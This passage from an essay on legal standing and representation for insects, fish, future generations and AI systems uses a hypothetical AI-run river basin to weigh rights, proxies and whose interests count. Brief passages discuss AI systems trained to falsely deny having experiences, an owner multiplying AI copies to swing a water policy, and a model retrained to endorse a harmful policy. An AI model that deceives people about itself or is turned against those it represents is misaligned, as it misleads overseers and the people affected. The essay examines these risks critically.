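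Sebo then chooses numbers that he considers too sceptical. He gives the "being human" theory a one in four chance of being right and each of the six other versions a one in eight chance. He assumes that insects have a one in eight chance of qualifying under the three undemanding versions and no chance under the rest.

3 × ⅛ × ⅛ = 3/64, or about 4.7%

Even on these assumptions, there is roughly a one in twenty chance that many insects are legal persons, far above one in a thousand.

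The figures are only illustrative, and someone nearly certain that only humans can be legal persons would get a much lower result. A bigger problem is that a one in twenty chance that insects deserve legal protection is a reason to take precautions, but not necessarily to make them legal persons. Sebo partly accepts this. He would be content with an intermediate status, and notes that France and the United Kingdom already have something like one for animals, but he insists that insects get some protection for their own sakes.

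### Duties, numbers and welfare laws

The New York judges' point about duties has a longer history. The law professor Richard Cupp argues that a legal community normally expects its members to accept responsibilities along with their rights, and animals cannot. Babies cannot either, but Cupp's word "normally" leaves room for them, since they belong to families and a species whose adults do bear duties. This makes the argument depend mostly on membership of the human species. Nobody needs a genetic test to establish a right to life, and Sebo asks why a fact about someone's genes should matter so much.

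The argument from duties also has the awkward result that it excludes elephants, which can probably suffer, but might admit an AI system that reliably kept its contracts and felt nothing.

A more practical worry is the number of possible claimants. Sebo cites an estimate of a quintillion living insects, about 120 million for each human. No court could hear them individually. He suggests that a judge could hear the claims of all the insects on a company's farms at once, in "the ultimate class action lawsuit". He also points out that weaker interests can mean weaker rights, and that even a human right to life permits killing in self-defence. If treating every insect as it deserves proves impossible, he thinks we should conclude that the world is tragic rather than that the insects had no claim.

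Standing may be manageable on those terms, but welfare weights are harder to limit. Suppose the basin has 180 trillion insects, the average number for its 1.5 million people. Policy A reduces each insect's welfare by a millionth of a unit, and the AI administrator multiplies this by a one in twenty chance that insects matter. The total loss is 9 million units, more than four times what citizens gain by choosing Policy A over Policy B. The water policy would then depend on a guess about insect minds. A right to be represented before a tribunal would not have this effect, because the tribunal could hear the insects' case and still give it little weight.

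Many people who care about animals would rather improve welfare law than make animals claimants. A legislature can specify the size of a cage or ban a method of slaughter without deciding whether a hen is a person, and inspectors can check that farmers comply. Fletcher observed that American animals already benefit from laws that punish cruelty and laws that let affected humans sue. In the basin, the legislature could forbid the AI administrator to let the river fall below the level fish need, and allow any resident to sue if it did. That would probably do more for the fish than a right to appear as claimants under a vague law.

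Welfare law has gaps, however. The main US law, the Animal Welfare Act, does not cover animals raised for food or most laboratory mice, and private citizens cannot sue to enforce it. Welfare law also depends on legislators wanting to protect animals. The New York judges left Happy to the legislature, but she could not vote for or against its members. The fish are in the same position if the legislature that gave them a weight of zero also writes the rules on river levels.

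### Could an AI system join the electorate?

Animals can only receive protection from a political system, but an AI system might also take part in one. It could read a bill, write a speech about it and cast a vote. Neither having these abilities nor being affected by the result is by itself enough to entitle it to take part.

Regulation already affects AI systems. A chess program has something like an interest in winning, because it works towards a goal, but a virus has interests in that sense too. Anyone who thinks affected parties should have a say, but does not want to enfranchise viruses, must add conditions. One possible condition is political patiency, which means having properties that make an entity's interests politically important for its own sake. These properties might include sentience, which is the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad, and a sense of self. Another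 possible condition is political agency, the ability to act politically on purpose or to make political judgements.

A fish may be a moral patient without being an agent, while today's chess programs are probably neither. A future AI system might be an agent that can argue about the river's welfare weights but has no experiences of its own. It is much less clear whether such a system should have a say.

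Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could qualify as a claimant. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's view that people are free and equal citizens because they have two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them, and the other is the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. They argue that neither requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person, with claims on society that do not depend on anyone else's interests.

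They also argue against requiring sentience for citizenship. The state would need a test for sentience, and no agreed test exists even for humans. If standing depended on how much someone could feel, a person whose illness dulled their pleasures would be a lesser citizen. Liberal governments do not examine people's inner lives before giving them a vote, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think they should not start with AI.

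The main difficulty is what a claim by such a system would protect. Stone's third condition is that relief must benefit the right-holder. If a court gives the fish more water, they may live and avoid suffering. If it gives a system with no feelings more electricity, it is unclear whether anyone is better off. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would answer that an autonomous agent's freedom to pursue its chosen ends is what matters, and that welfare matters because such agents choose it. That is a respectable view of human freedom, but surely part of its appeal is that humans mind when someone wrecks their plans.

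They do not think any current AI system is a person. Language models can analyse moral questions well but do not act on the answers consistently, and it is still fanciful to imagine one pursuing its own vision of a good life over many years. They also do not want future artificial persons to have the same rights as humans. "One person, one vote" does not work for a system that can copy itself at will and later merge the copies, because nobody can say how many persons it is.

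If a system did have a mind like ours, excluding it could wrong it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds Emma, a conscious computer emulation of a human brain who is as intelligent as an adult human. To make her safe and useful, the company deceives her, erases her memories and deletes beliefs it dislikes, including the belief that humans should not dominate AI systems. She must follow rules that others make, cannot vote or own property, and may not develop political opinions, in case they annoy customers. Bradley and Saad count this exclusion as one of ten wrongs the company does her, because rational agents with her abilities have a strong interest in having some say in the arrangements they live under.

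The argument is persuasive about Emma, but it takes as given nearly everything that people dispute about real systems. It supports the conclusion that if developers ever build something like Emma, they cannot justify excluding her merely by pointing out that she runs on a computer. It does not establish that she should have a vote. A right to petition, or to have a tribunal hear her complaints, would give her some say without the problem of how to count her copies.

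### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have already denied legal personhood to AI systems. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and features of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its courts and agencies from recognising AI, animals, plants, land or bodies of water as legal persons. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and stop them from marrying or owning property. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen states have considered bills of this kind since 2022. They also cite a 2026 declaration, backed by a range of political and civil organisations, that opposes both giving AI systems personhood and designing them so that they deserve it.

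There is a good argument for these laws. If a company could make its AI system a legal person, it might blame the system for any harm, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot, and leave victims to sue something with no money. Alexander and colleagues also think the law works better if it treats systems like today's as objects and holds people responsible. But they suspect this approach will become harder to sustain if some future systems closely resemble humans.

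A legislature could keep developers liable for harm caused by their AI systems, whatever the systems' legal status, without permanently banning every kind of personhood. Declaring by statute that AI systems are non-sentient, as the Ohio bill would, is stranger because a statute cannot determine whether they are sentient. If evidence of sentience appeared later, a court bound by such a law would have to ignore it, as the Colorado court ignored the evidence about elephants.

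The bans would not stop humans from raising the treatment of AI systems, just as people can sue over the treatment of whales even if they cannot sue in the whales' name. A legislature could also pass welfare rules for AI without lifting the bans. Public support for such rules might be considerable. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts forecast what share of citizens would favour rights for conscious AI systems if such systems existed. The median forecasts were 50% for basic protection from harm and 30% for civil rights beyond that, though the experts disagreed widely.

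### When an AI system wants the goal changed

Suppose the upstream country has a data centre that uses river water for cooling. The AI systems running there ask for their welfare to count in the AI administrator's objective, which currently gives it zero weight. Even if some of them were moral patients, their request would raise problems that a request from the farmer, or from someone acting for the fish, would not.

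An AI system's owner can copy it cheaply. If foreigners have a weight of one, Policy A scores 7 million and Policy B scores 8 million. Now suppose that each copy of an AI system also has a weight of one, and that Policy A supplies more cooling water, worth 1 unit to each copy.

| Copies running | Policy A | Policy B | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 million | 8 million | B |
| 500,000 | 7.5 million | 8 million | B |
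| 1,500,000 | 8.5 million | 8 million | A |

The data centre's owner could start another million copies of the AI system and so reverse the country's water policy, taking water from 500,000 people. If AI systems could vote, their votes would be as easy to multiply. Allowing them to object is safer, because a tribunal can answer a million identical objections together, but it would still have to decide how much was at stake. If each copy can suffer, harming a million of them may be a million times as bad as harming one, though perhaps not if they all have exactly the same experience. Philosophers have not settled this, so a rule that copies always count as one could be a serious mistake.

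Designers can also choose what an AI system wants. Parents influence their children's wishes, but they cannot put a child through thousands of trials and keep the version that gives the answer they want. A developer could train a system to care deeply about cooling water, and the system might then ask for it sincerely. Bradley and Saad discuss a similar problem with consent. If Emma's makers train her until she agrees to her treatment, her agreement cannot justify the training, because she was trained before she agreed.

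The same difficulty applies when an AI system makes no complaint. Developers have reasons to train systems to say that they are content or that they have no feelings. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports a median expert estimate that 11.5% of conscious AI systems would systematically and falsely deny having experiences. A tribunal would therefore need evidence besides what a system says about itself, such as records of its training, tests of how it behaves when a choice requires it to give something up, and research on how it works inside. Assessing an elephant's needs is easier in one respect, because nobody has designed the elephant's behaviour to influence judges.

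If the systems in the data centre win a higher weight, their owner profits, because it gets more water and can sell more computing. The 22 slaves who tried to petition Congress in 1837 may have signed what their owner wanted, but an AI system's maker has far more control over its wishes than a slaveholder had over a slave's. If the law made each system a fictional person with a vote, like a company with a seat in parliament, the owner would in effect have all the votes. Court rules could at least require a claimant to disclose who owns the system, who trained it and who is paying for the case, and could require someone independent of the owner to bring the claim.

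These problems arise when an AI system makes a claim about its own interests. It does not need standing to help with someone else's claim. If a system finds that the AI administrator gives foreigners a weight of zero, the farmer can use its analysis in her own case, and the tribunal can check the arithmetic in the usual way. Refusing standing to today's AI systems therefore does very little harm to the foreigners, the later residents and the fish.

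It would be awkward if the AI administrator itself asked to change its objective in favour of AI systems, because it would also be the main source of the figures. It holds the data on the river and predicts what each policy will do. Engineers who do not depend on it would have to rerun its calculations before anyone acted on the request.

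## Who may speak for those who cannot speak for themselves?

The basin's fish and its later residents cannot instruct a lawyer, so whoever speaks for them does so without their permission. An elected representative gets her authority from voters, who can contradict her in public and vote her out. In a 2001 article, the philosopher John O'Neill pointed out that someone who represents nature or future generations is neither authorized by them nor accountable to them. She also cannot claim to share their position, as a farmer might when she represents farmers. Her authority has to rest largely on how well she knows their interests and how much she cares about them, and other people have to judge both.

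Suppose the upstream country appoints a proxy for the fish, and she drops her objection to Policy A in return for a hatchery. If the hatchery fails, the fish will die, and they can't sue her for accepting too little, as a human client could.

### Citizens, claim-makers and trustees

Robert Goodin, who later defended the worldwide electorate, argued in a 1996 article that nature's interests deserve representation but that only people can vote. He proposed that citizens count nature's interests among their own, so that someone who cares about a river votes partly on its behalf. He expected public debate to encourage this, because people who must justify their views to others have to think about interests besides their own.

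A laboratory game offers some support. In a study published in 2017, Japanese researchers led by Yoshio Kamijo asked groups of three to choose between a larger payment that reduced what later groups could earn and a smaller one that did not. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the smaller payment, compared with 60% of groups in which one member had the job of speaking for later groups. But the stakes were small, so the result may not carry over to decisions in which people could lose their water or jobs.

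In the basin, Policy A gives today's citizens 2 million more units than Policy B but gives people a century from now 30 million fewer. A citizen who votes for the largest total will choose Policy B if she counts each unit lost by later residents as more than a fifteenth of a unit gained by citizens. But if 499,000 of the million citizens vote this way and the rest vote for their own benefit, Policy A still wins. A proxy with standing could raise the later residents' objection even if hardly any citizens agreed with her.

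Goodin's approach also has an awkward precedent in James Mill's 1820 argument that women did not need the vote because the interests of their fathers or husbands included theirs. Women were eventually able to contradict him, and his own son presented their petition to Parliament. Fish have no way to correct a citizen who is sure she has their interests at heart.

The political theorist Michael Saward treats representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience, and an election as only one way to support that claim. He discusses the singer Bono, who said he represented many Africans who had no voice, and admitted they had not asked him to. On Saward's account, we should ask who is making such a claim, how they portray the people they say they represent, and who has a chance to reject the claim.

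It matters how a speaker portrays the represented, because they cannot correct the portrayal. One speaker may describe fish as individuals that can suffer, and another as a stock to be kept large enough for fishing. The *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), from the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, has a foreword in the voice of Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old in 2050. She thanks people for their difficult decisions and reports that the air is clean. A rival speaker could just as easily invent a child who complains that there are no jobs because her country turned industry away.

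Saward welcomes such rivals, which is the main strength of his approach. But if neither child exists, the audience may believe whichever story is better written.

Trust law is stricter. A trustee who manages property for someone else must be loyal to that person, take reasonable care and keep accounts, and a court can remove one who fails. Courts are also used to beneficiaries who do not exist yet. Under an English statute of 1958, a judge can agree to a change in a family trust on behalf of unborn grandchildren, but only if the change would benefit them.

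These duties are easier to apply to money than to a river, because almost any grandchild would rather have a larger trust fund, while later residents might prefer a hospital to a full aquifer. Someone also has to take a bad trustee to court, so a trustee for the fish would need legal duties that outsiders could enforce. A biologist could then challenge the hatchery deal.

### Commissioners in Israel and Hungary

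Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, headed by a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from public bodies and give opinions on bills in about a dozen fields, though not defence. He had no veto, but he could ask for time to prepare an opinion, and a short delay can greatly reduce the chances of passing a bill that has a deadline.

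Many members of the Knesset came to resent the interference and the cost. When Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, nobody replaced him. Two researchers later cited this as a warning against making commissioners too powerful, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review of the Welsh law by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament.

Hungary's parliament elected an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, as its first ombudsman for future generations in 2008. Members of the public could complain to him, and he could demand documents, investigate polluters and go to court over environmental damage. In 2010 the Fidesz party won more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to write a new constitution. It then merged the separate ombudsmen into one office in January 2012. The ombudsman for future generations became a deputy, who can investigate and advise but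 generally has to ask the chief ombudsman to use the stronger powers.

Future people kept some protection. Hungary's president, János Áder, challenged a bill that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The Constitutional Court blocked it in 2018, partly because the state must preserve groundwater for later generations.

The newest posts are less independent. Glenn Micallef has been the European Commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport since December 2024. He can influence proposals early, but he belongs to the executive that an independent proxy would have to criticise. The UN's Declaration on Future Generations, which member states adopted in September 2024, envisages the Secretary-General appointing a special envoy. An envoy can advise and attract publicity but cannot compel states to act.

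| Office | Who appoints | Information | Delay | Courts | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2001–06 | Parliament | Could demand it | Could seek time to comment on bills | No right to sue | Ended after one term |
| Hungary, 2008–11 | Two-thirds of parliament | Could demand it | Could try to halt environmental damage | Could bring environmental cases | Became a deputy's post |
| Wales, since 2016 | First Minister | Can demand it in a formal review | None | No express right to sue | Still exists |
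| EU, since 2024 | EU governments and parliament | Through the Commission | One vote in the Commission | None of his own | Still exists |

The offices with the most power lasted the shortest time, but two cases do not show that power was the reason. Fidesz weakened many institutions that could restrain it, and might have weakened the Hungarian office even if that office had only given advice.

### What the Welsh commissioner can compel

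The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires public bodies, including Welsh ministers, to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The First Minister appoints a commissioner to promote this and act as a guardian for future generations. Derek Walker has held the post since 2023 and will serve until 2030.

Section 20 of the Act lets Walker review whether a public body is safeguarding future generations' ability to meet their needs. He can require the body to hand over relevant information, unless another law forbids it, and he publishes his recommendations. The body must then "take all reasonable steps" to follow them, unless it is satisfied that it has a good reason not to or decides on a different course. It must publish its response and explain any refusal.

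The commissioner can compel a public body to provide information and reasons, but not to change its policy. Walker told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that this was not a strong power, though it was the strongest he had. His deputy compared the job to coaching. The Welsh Language Commissioner, by contrast, can enforce legal standards.

By March 2026 the office had used the review power only twice, both times under Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe. She said that threatening to use it had sometimes been enough. Reviews cost extra, and a change in accounting rules had stopped Walker from setting money aside for one. In July 2026 he nevertheless announced a review of how ministers and public bodies plan for energy (Business News Wales, *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet*, 2026).

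According to Price (2026), in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, Walker asked that November for a halt to approvals of new AI data centres in Wales until national guidance and safeguards exist, and for decisions on them to follow the 2015 Act. Campaigners were already asking for something similar. In its petition *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales*, the environmental group Friends of the Earth warned about the electricity and water that data centres use, and complained that some councils had approved them without fully considering the effects on people, wildlife and the climate.

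Unlike Walker, Welsh ministers can stop a council from approving a data centre. In September they prevented Cardiff Council from deciding on a data centre at a park-and-ride site (Molloy, 2026, *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*). In November they took over the decision on a huge data centre in the east of the city, less than 24 hours before councillors were due to meet (Shipton, 2026, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*).

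Ministers took both steps before Walker's call, so neither was a response to it. They had apparently not agreed to a general pause by 4 December, when the countryside charity CPRW was still urging them to introduce one (Shipton (2026), *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who leads a different government, had said in September that he would not go as far as a moratorium. He thought data centres could attract investment (James (2026), *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*).

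Ministers would have to publish their reasons for rejecting the pause if Walker made it a formal recommendation of his energy review. A public appeal by the commissioner does not by itself require them to explain a refusal.

His wider record is mixed. In 2025 he made 50 recommendations to public bodies, and by July 2026 they had adopted 22% and accepted another 30%, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing for the new Welsh government. His own office made this count, and it doesn't measure what public bodies would have done without the advice. The previous government had refused to ring-fence money for preventing problems such as ill health, arguing that public bodies should control their own budgets. In BBC News' *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*, Walker warned that Wales was not on target to meet its health, climate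 and nature goals.

A government can also reopen a question that an earlier one settled. Ministers turned down a motorway around Newport in 2019, after Howe opposed it. In October 2026, before an announcement about the same motorway, Walker urged those ministers' successors not to "take Wales backwards", according to *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* (Price, 2026).

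Members of the public have had little success in enforcing the Act themselves. In 2019 a judge refused to let campaigners use it against a school closure, describing the Act as vague and aspirational. The minister then responsible for the Act told the Senedd committee that withholding enforceable rights was an "intentional policy choice". Some public bodies defended that choice because they are more open with an adviser than with someone who might sue them. The committee found opinion fairly evenly divided, but recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges. Plaid Cymru, the party now in government, has promised to review the Act.

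If the basin had a commissioner with Welsh powers, she could require the water agency to disclose the AI administrator's discount rate and its groundwater forecast. If the rate were 3%, everyone could see how little the later residents' losses counted. She could recommend a lower rate, but the agency could publish a refusal and continue pumping. She might have no power over a rate that the legislature had written into law, because the Welsh review power covers ministers and other public bodies, not laws the Senedd passes.

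### Two rivers with guardians

New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to settle a dispute with the river's Māori tribes that had lasted more than a century. Two people, known together as Te Pou Tupua, speak and act for it. The government nominates one and the tribes with interests in the river nominate the other, but both must act for the river, not for whoever nominated them. Three advisers support them. A larger group, which includes tribes, councils and river users, prepares a strategy for the whole river. The settlement also created a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health.

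Having two guardians makes it harder for either the government or the tribes alone to control who speaks for the river and what they say. It could also lead to deadlock, and a guardian who wants another term has some reason to please whoever nominated her.

The settlement gave the tribes a much larger role in decisions about the river, including plans to rebuild Whanganui's port. Its effect on the water is less clear. The law left existing rights in place, so a hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from the headwaters under permits that run until 2039. Soil from eroding hills and bacteria from farms still wash into the river. Even if the water became cleaner, it would be hard to separate the guardians' influence from that of changes in farming.

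Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised the Atrato River as a holder of rights in 2016. Illegal gold miners were polluting it with mercury, and the court held that the state had failed to protect the river and the mainly Black and Indigenous communities beside it. It told the government and the communities to choose guardians. The government appointed its environment ministry, and the communities set up a group of 14, with one man and one woman from each of seven organisations. The court also ordered plans to clean the river, stop the illegal mining and secure the local food supply, and told public watchdogs to monitor the work.

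The Atrato guardians have helped write those plans and have kept national attention on the river, but illegal mining has continued. Years after the ruling, UN satellite surveys still ranked Chocó, where most of the river flows, among the three Colombian regions with the most gold mining along riverbeds. The community guardians have also had little money and have faced threats from armed groups.

The Atrato's guardians seem to have a stronger legal position than the Welsh commissioner because they have a court order. But they cannot do much with an order against mining where armed groups control the territory and the state cannot enforce it. A similar order might work quite well in the basin, where officials control the sluices.

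### How proxies go wrong

A government can capture a proxy by appointing somebody agreeable or by controlling the budget. Ministers both appoint and fund the Welsh commissioner. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee considered this a threat to the office's independence and suggested that the Senedd take over both tasks. That would help when ministers want to silence a critic and parliament does not, but it would have done little in Hungary, where one party controlled both the government and parliament. The Atrato has a related problem, since its official guardian is a ministry of the state whose failures led to the case.

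Proxies also have their own political views. In November 2024 Walker wrote to Wales's First Minister about calls for peace in Palestine, according to a list of press releases from the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. In an opinion piece for Nation.Cymru, a writer objected to the commissioner's description of growth as a 20th-century economic strategy, and asked how people in poverty would cope while a new one took effect. People in 2100 may well be glad of peace and less wasteful industry, but they may also be glad of economic growth, which would leave them richer. Holding the office doesn't give the commissioner special knowledge of which they will prefer.

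One remedy is to limit a proxy's formal powers to losses that later people cannot reverse and would almost certainly regret, such as a drained aquifer. The proxy could still give opinions on other subjects, but public bodies would not have to answer them.

Proxies for the same group can make opposite claims in good faith. Walker wants to pause data centres for the sake of future generations, but the centres' supporters can say that those generations will benefit from the investment and specialist careers listed in Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales*. An animal welfare group and a conservation group might disagree about the basin's fish. If an invasive species is eating the native ones, the conservation group may want to poison the invaders, and the welfare group may object because the invaders can presumably suffer as much as the natives.

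A tribunal should probably hear both groups, even if one holds the official post, and ask each what evidence would change its mind. This will not always produce an answer.

Abolition of the proxy's office is the hardest failure to prevent, because a proxy who does the job well will annoy the people who can abolish it. Suppose a strong proxy would save later residents 1 million units a year, but the government would abolish the office after five years. A weak proxy would save only 200,000 units a year but last for 40 years. The weak proxy would save more in total, 8 million units compared with 5 million. The strong proxy would save more if the country will make its most damaging decisions soon, or if the weak proxy turns out to save nothing.

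A constitution can make a proxy harder to abolish, but Hungary's governing party had enough seats to replace the constitution. A more modest protection would delay any cut in the proxy's powers until after the next election. Voters could then consider the cut first, though future generations would still have no vote.

Walker has also asked the Senedd to set up a Committee for the Future like those in Finland and Lithuania (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, *Future generations don't have a vote*). Legislators may be less inclined to abolish a body they run themselves, but also less inclined to use it against their own party.

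### Could an AI model be the proxy?

An AI model could read every study of the river and answer questions at any hour on behalf of the fish or future residents. It would also have no career to protect. But its answers would be useful only if they were accurate, and accuracy is hard to test for these groups.

Researchers can test how well a model represents living people. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. The model's answers matched the people's real answers about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model did about 85% as well as the people themselves (69 ÷ 81). Newer models may do better. However, the method requires interviewing people at length and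 comparing the model's answers with theirs, and neither is possible with people who have not yet been born.

Animals cannot answer a survey, but they do react to what happens to them. In 2022 Elodie Briefer and colleagues reported on 7,414 calls from 411 pigs, recorded in situations ranging from suckling to castration. A neural network distinguished calls made in pleasant situations from calls made in unpleasant ones about 92% of the time. The researchers had decided in advance which situations were pleasant. Castration is clearly unpleasant, but the test does not show that a model could predict how a pig would weigh more space against better food.

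Choice experiments would be a better test. Biologists have long measured how hard a hen will push against a weighted door to reach a nest or a place to scratch. A model could predict the results of a new experiment before anyone ran it. For the basin, biologists could let fish choose between tanks with different temperatures and flows, then compare their choices with the model's predictions. Even accurate predictions would not fully show what is good for an animal, because it may choose something that harms it later.

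A model that can identify what animals need may still not argue for it. In a 2025 study, Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues gave language models about 1,000 statements that favoured some species over others. The models reliably recognised the bias but seldom called it wrong. When the researchers asked for text about farmed animals, the models often made excuses for harming them, but they tended to refuse to do this for other animals. The study tested the models' moral attitudes, which developers can change with further training. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model as an independent proxy. A developer with a government contract could train it to find Policy A acceptable, and the fish it represents could not detect the change.

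The closest we could come to testing whether a model can predict what later residents will need is to train one only on texts written before 1926, ask it what people a century later would need, and compare its answers with what people want today. The model would probably predict that we need clean water, but it would be much less likely to predict that we want some of it to cool data centres. Good results would be encouraging, but the next hundred years might bring bigger changes than the last hundred.

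A model is also poorly suited to being a trustee. A court can remove a trustee who betrays the beneficiaries and make her pay for the damage. A model has no money, and removing it may achieve little if officials can replace it with another that gives the same answers. Officials could also ask it a question in many ways and publish only the answer they liked.

These problems are much smaller if a human trustee uses the model and remains responsible for what she says. She could ask it to find gaps in the agency's forecasts, then publish her exact questions so that critics could try them on other developers' models. If the models gave different estimates of how much water the fish need, she would know which measurements to ask a biologist for.

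The trustee should avoid relying on the same model that runs the AI administrator. If that model underestimates how fast the groundwater is falling, the administrator will pump too much, and a trustee relying on the same estimate will see no reason to object.

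## Who should decide whose interests an AI administrator counts?

The best argument against new rights to object is that a good enough AI administrator would make them unnecessary. If it weighted everyone in the basin correctly and correctly estimated each person's loss, it would already have chosen Policy B, and the downstream farmer would have her water. If each foreigner stood to lose only 3 units, it would have chosen Policy A and left the farmer worse off. But it would have counted her loss in full, so it is not obvious what she could complain about.

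A tribunal that reviews an AI administrator's decisions might add more mistakes than it corrects. Suppose the system decides 990 out of 1,000 cases correctly, and a tribunal that reviews every decision is right 90% of the time. On average, the tribunal would correct 9 of the system's 10 mistakes but overturn 99 of its 990 correct decisions, so the total number of mistakes would rise from 10 to 100.

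This is a serious argument, and pointing to the mistakes of today's systems does not answer it. But it assumes that somebody has already worked out whose interests matter, what those interests are and how to combine them.

### Three decisions that come first

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) examines AI systems designed to follow the combined values of society instead of values their designers picked. Some designers like this approach because it seems fairer than imposing their own views, others because it seems to spare them from thinking about ethics. Baum argues that they still have to think about ethics and that the approach only partly avoids imposing their views, because there are many ways to combine a society's values and they lead to different results. The designers have to choose whose values to include, how to measure them and how to combine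 them.

Baum calls the first of these choices "standing", but he means being included in the calculation, not having a right to bring a challenge, so "inclusion" is clearer here. His example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Passengers like to arrive early, while everyone else would prefer less pollution. One study he cites found that how a car is programmed can change its energy use per mile by 13%. A car that learns only from its passengers excludes everyone else, even if nobody thought of this as a decision.

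Measuring what people value is difficult because people are inconsistent. An environmentalist may drive fast but say people should drive slowly, so a system that learns from her behavior will drive faster than one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, which found rates from −6% to infinity. At a negative rate, later losses count for more than present ones, and at an infinite rate they count for nothing. Officials who told an AI administrator to use "the public's discount rate" could therefore get almost any policy on groundwater, depending on which study they used.

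Even perfect measurements would leave the problem of combining them. Suppose three groups of equal size rank policies A, B and C, where C diverts water from another river.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream farmers | A | B | C |
| Downstream farmers | B | C | A |
| City residents | C | A | B |

If two-thirds of a group prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, the majority's preferences form a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. A system could break the circle by asking how strongly people feel, but someone has to decide how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's.

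Baum argues that this decision can't simply be left to the AI, because the system needs some people to consult before it can work out whom to include by consulting people. This is the boundary problem again, and he gives the example of women in the United States, who first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. If the upstream legislature tells its AI administrator only to "do what people want", the system will probably start with whatever records it has. If those are the electoral roll and the upstream water bills, it will leave out the foreigners from the start.

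Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) similarly argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's opinions moves the moral choices to a different part of the design, where they may be harder to see. An objective that adds up welfare instead of opinions needs the same choices, because someone has to decide whose welfare to include and what improves it.

### Starting with humankind

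The best-known attempt to keep designers' own values out of an AI system is coherent extrapolated volition, the goal that *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes for a superintelligent AI. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone trying to help Fred would realise that he really wants box B. Yudkowsky's AI would do this for everyone alive. It would model each person's mind, predict what that person would want if they knew more, had longer to think and were more like the person they wish they were, and act where these predicted wishes agree.

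A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement here doesn't mean a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for people's improved wishes to stop the AI from acting than to make it act.

He expected the first version to contain mistakes, so he wanted people's improved wishes to be able to rewrite the whole procedure. The system would start with the billions of humans alive today, who could choose to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in a later round. But he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and he accepted that different starting points might lead to different final arrangements, each of which looks best by its own standards.

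Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the same proposal, gives several reasons for starting with living humans rather than all mammals. We might be wrong to think that mammals matter so much. If they do matter, people who had thought about it for long enough would realise this and protect them, whereas including them from the start might make a mistake permanent. The improved wishes of a squirrel might also be very strange. If the designers include mammals from the start, they may be unfair to people who care little about animals. Animal lovers could instead use their own share of influence to protect animals, and a small number of them might be enough, since few people would gain much from hurting animals.

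This last argument is less reassuring in the basin, where other people do gain from the harm. If the AI administrator started with upstream citizens alone, it would protect the foreigners only as far as the citizens' improved wishes did. Policy A wins at any weight below two-thirds, so for the administrator to reject it, the citizens would have to care about a foreigner's losses at least two-thirds as much as their own gains. They might care that much, but the foreigners would have no other protection.

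The Arbital page also gives a more troubling reason, which is that living people can protest or withdraw their support if a project ignores them, while animals and the dead cannot. This is a practical reason for a developer who needs allies, but a weak moral one, because it excludes beings for being unable to object. The page also applies it inconsistently. It includes young children and remote tribes who have never heard of AI, partly because they will live in the future that the AI creates, but many animals will live in that future too.

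The same page considers the possibility that 90% of people, even after reflection, would want to own artificial beings as slaves. As a safeguard, it suggests separately working out what the project's contributors would want on reflection, and letting them accept or reject the system's result for everyone. If they reject it, the system tries again, leaving out those parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if given the power. So even the proposal's defenders doubt that the system should run unchecked, but they give the veto only to the people who built and paid for it, not to the artificial beings it would harm.

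### Starting with every sentient being

A rival version would extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being, and designers would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Its supporters ask us to imagine a system that starts with only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. The men might decide on reflection to treat women fairly, but few women would want to rely on this. Animals have even more reason to worry, given how people treat farm animals now.

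It is hard to find out what animals would want. Baum notes that researchers who watch animals' behaviour or scan their brains still have to make sweeping assumptions to interpret the results. A pike that knew more and thought faster might want more small fish to eat, or it might no longer be much like a pike. Supporters of including animals reply that the small fish's wishes would count too, and that their wish not to suffer would be very strong.

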